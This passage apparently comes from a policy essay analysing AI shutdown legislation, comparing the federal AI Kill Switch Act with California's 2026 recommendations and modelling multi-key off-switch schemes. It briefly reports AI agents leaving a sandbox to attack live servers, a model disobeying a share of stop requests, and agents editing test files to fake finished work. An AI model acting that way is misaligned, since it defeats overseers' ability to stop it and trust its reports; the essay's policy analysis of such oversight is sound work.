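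DHS could counter that the test ended when OpenAI's agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live servers were not one. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on their assigned tasks, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing." A court would have to decide, probably long after the emergency was over.

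Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The draft is less clear, because it applies this test to the company and defines the technology by the cost of computing alone. A company that qualifies through one product might therefore also have to keep an off-switch for its unreleased models. The revenue test could also delay coverage. If "such technology" means the individual model, a model released in June 2026 has no revenue from 2025, so the company could not qualify through it until 2027 at the earliest.

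Even if all these questions had been resolved in DHS's favor, OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 August, because OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could have alerted DHS sooner, but it could not have told DHS which company should receive an order. The duty to preserve weights and records would have been more useful. Investigators could not run the model that had led the attack, but under the bill DHS could at least have demanded evidence about it.

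The bill does not fit the June case either. The concern was that people could misuse Fable 5, and the bill's list does not include a jailbreak that has not yet caused serious damage. Nobody claimed that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The bill also would not prevent Commerce from sending another export letter.

### California changes its mind

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Local News Matters (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would curtail innovation, and set up a group of experts to advise on rules. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which gave the state no power to shut down AI systems. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law lets companies and the public report critical safety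 incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and sets civil penalties for companies that don't comply.

In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order asked another group of experts how companies and the state could make sure somebody shuts down a dangerous model before it does more harm.

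Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. The developer would have to contain the problem first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. The following table compares these proposals with the federal bill, drawing on UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

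| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When officials can order a shutdown | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Models still in training or testing | Incidents during tests don't count | Shutdown plans must include stopping training |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
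| While the company appeals | Order stays in force | Order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| Proof that the off-switch works | DHS checks after an order | Independent experts test it regularly |

California's version is better designed for an AI that moves fast, because officials could act before the damage and would know beforehand whether the switch works. The tests would check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. They could also uncover organisational failures, such as OpenAI at first overlooking a leftover version of the attacking model in July.

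But 48 hours is a long time for an incident like the one in July, and the limit doesn't help until the company knows that something is wrong. The report also acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers, including any model whose weights somebody has published, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

The tests depend on auditors being free to fail a company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, who decide whether to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel therefore wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

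None of this is binding until the legislature acts. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), members can propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. Congress could also limit what states can do. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since described a version that would keep more protective state laws, but by late November she had not published the text.

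### Abuse, theft and vague triggers

A government with the power to switch off dangerous models could also use it against companies it dislikes. After the June order, the R Street Institute, a think tank, asked whether the government now had a kill switch for American AI companies every time somebody reported a vulnerability. The order also drew attention in other countries, whose companies lost access overnight. Christakis (2026) replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real security concern and should not be read as a deliberate switch against Europe. That may be right, but it is hard to tell a mistake from an abuse when officials give no public reasons.

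The usual remedy is to add procedural requirements. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), technology policy specialist Martijn Rasser proposes that officials should have to prove their case with independently checked findings, and that an order should lapse if they miss a deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company's petition is treated as rejected if an official ignores it. This difference matters most when the evidence is weak, because officials then have the strongest reason not to answer.

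Criminals or a foreign government could abuse the switch as well. In 2024 the Center for New American Security proposed AI chips that work only while they have a valid licence, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls the "ultimate kill switch". Cancelling the licences could stop copies of a model that no developer controls, if the copies run on such chips. But anyone who stole the authority to cancel licences could shut down hospitals and banks too. A 2024 academic report, summarised on Slashdot, warned that cybercriminals might target such a remote switch. Having developers refuse to serve customers, as in June, adds less risk, because they can already do that.

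Laws on shutdown also have to define what counts as an emergency. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen find that lawmakers have left it unclear what a kill switch should shut off and who should use it. The AI Kill Switch Act shows why this is difficult. An agent that pursues a goal nobody intended could be attacking a power grid or editing a test file to make its work look finished. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to obey 0.3% of verified stop requests on one benchmark. At that rate, if a developer's customers sent a million such requests a day and DHS counted every failure as interference, DHS would have 3,000 incidents to consider daily.

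Supporters can fairly answer that a narrow list would miss problems nobody has foreseen, and that the proportionate response to 3,000 trivial failures is to do nothing. A broad trigger is tolerable if it leads only to small measures, but this one can also lead to a complete shutdown, limited only by a judgement about what is proportionate.

### Too useful to switch off

Officials and companies may also be afraid to use a shutdown switch that works. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about how businesses would keep running if DHS shut down a model they rely on. The more heavily businesses rely on a model, the stronger the evidence officials will want before shutting it down.

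Suppose a model might be about to cause $1 billion in damage, which is one of California's thresholds for a catastrophe, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it. Shutting down is worth the cost when

probability of the damage × $1 billion > cost per day × days of shutdown

| Cost of the shutdown per day | Probability needed, 3 days | Probability needed, 18 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 6% | 36% |
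| $100 million | 30% | Never worth it |

The figures are invented, but they show why being able to end a shutdown quickly matters. If officials can check a claim in three days, they can justify acting on a suspicion that is wrong more than nine times in ten. If the shutdown is likely to last 18 days, they need much better evidence, and if customers also depend heavily on the model, no evidence would justify shutting it down.

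Customers lose less on each day of a shutdown if they have an alternative ready. The AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS consider plans for moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, which presumably spared many customers the worst disruption, though not Legion.

Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, defends it with the slogan "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work. He is probably right, but if hospitals start using an agent because it has an off-switch, switching it off will do more harm than it would have done before. The wholesaler can do without its agent for a week and close accounts by hand, provided it still employs someone who knows how.

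### Company, regulator or both

The developer can usually stop its own model fastest, and it holds the logs. Businesses that use agents can also have their own switches. Axios reports that MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells one that halts a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. But a company that stops its own product loses money, and it may persuade itself that the alarm is false. It also can't stop another company's product. ControlAI points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in a rival's system could spend hours or days finding the right person there and persuading them to act.

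A regulator could order several companies to stop at once and would lose no sales. But it would know less than the companies, and it might be slower or have political motives. It would also need people who can judge technical claims. The obvious candidate in the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff, according to Rasser.

He proposes to build an independent agency around it. The agency would review the most advanced models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers run their own tests. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim against what it already knew about the model. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring, while more serious findings might lead to restricted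 access. In June, this would have given the government options between ignoring the claim and cutting off access worldwide.

A 72-hour review is better suited to a dispute over a jailbreak than to an agent that has escaped control. In July, a review that began with the first message on the agents' board would have ended after the break-in. That is a good reason to leave the first response to the developer, as California proposes.

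For slower decisions, several parties could share control of the off-switch. Suppose the developer, the regulator and an independent auditor each have a key. Suppose also that each has a 2% chance per year of misusing its key or losing it to a thief, and a 95% chance of responding within an hour in an emergency.

| Keys needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a timely shutdown in an emergency |
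| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator's key only | 2% | 95% |
| Any one of the three | 5.9% | 99.99% |
| Any two of the three | 0.12% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 86% |

Requiring any two keys is better than relying on the regulator alone, because one thief or vindictive official can't shut the model down and one absent or unwilling party can't block a shutdown. It is also better than an order that the developer carries out, because the regulator and auditor could act without the developer if their keys worked directly on its servers.

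The numbers depend on the three parties failing independently and agreeing on what counts as an emergency. In June, the developer saw a jailbreak as a routine bug, while the government saw it as a cyber weapon. The auditor would have had the deciding key, so it would have mattered a great deal who chose the auditor.
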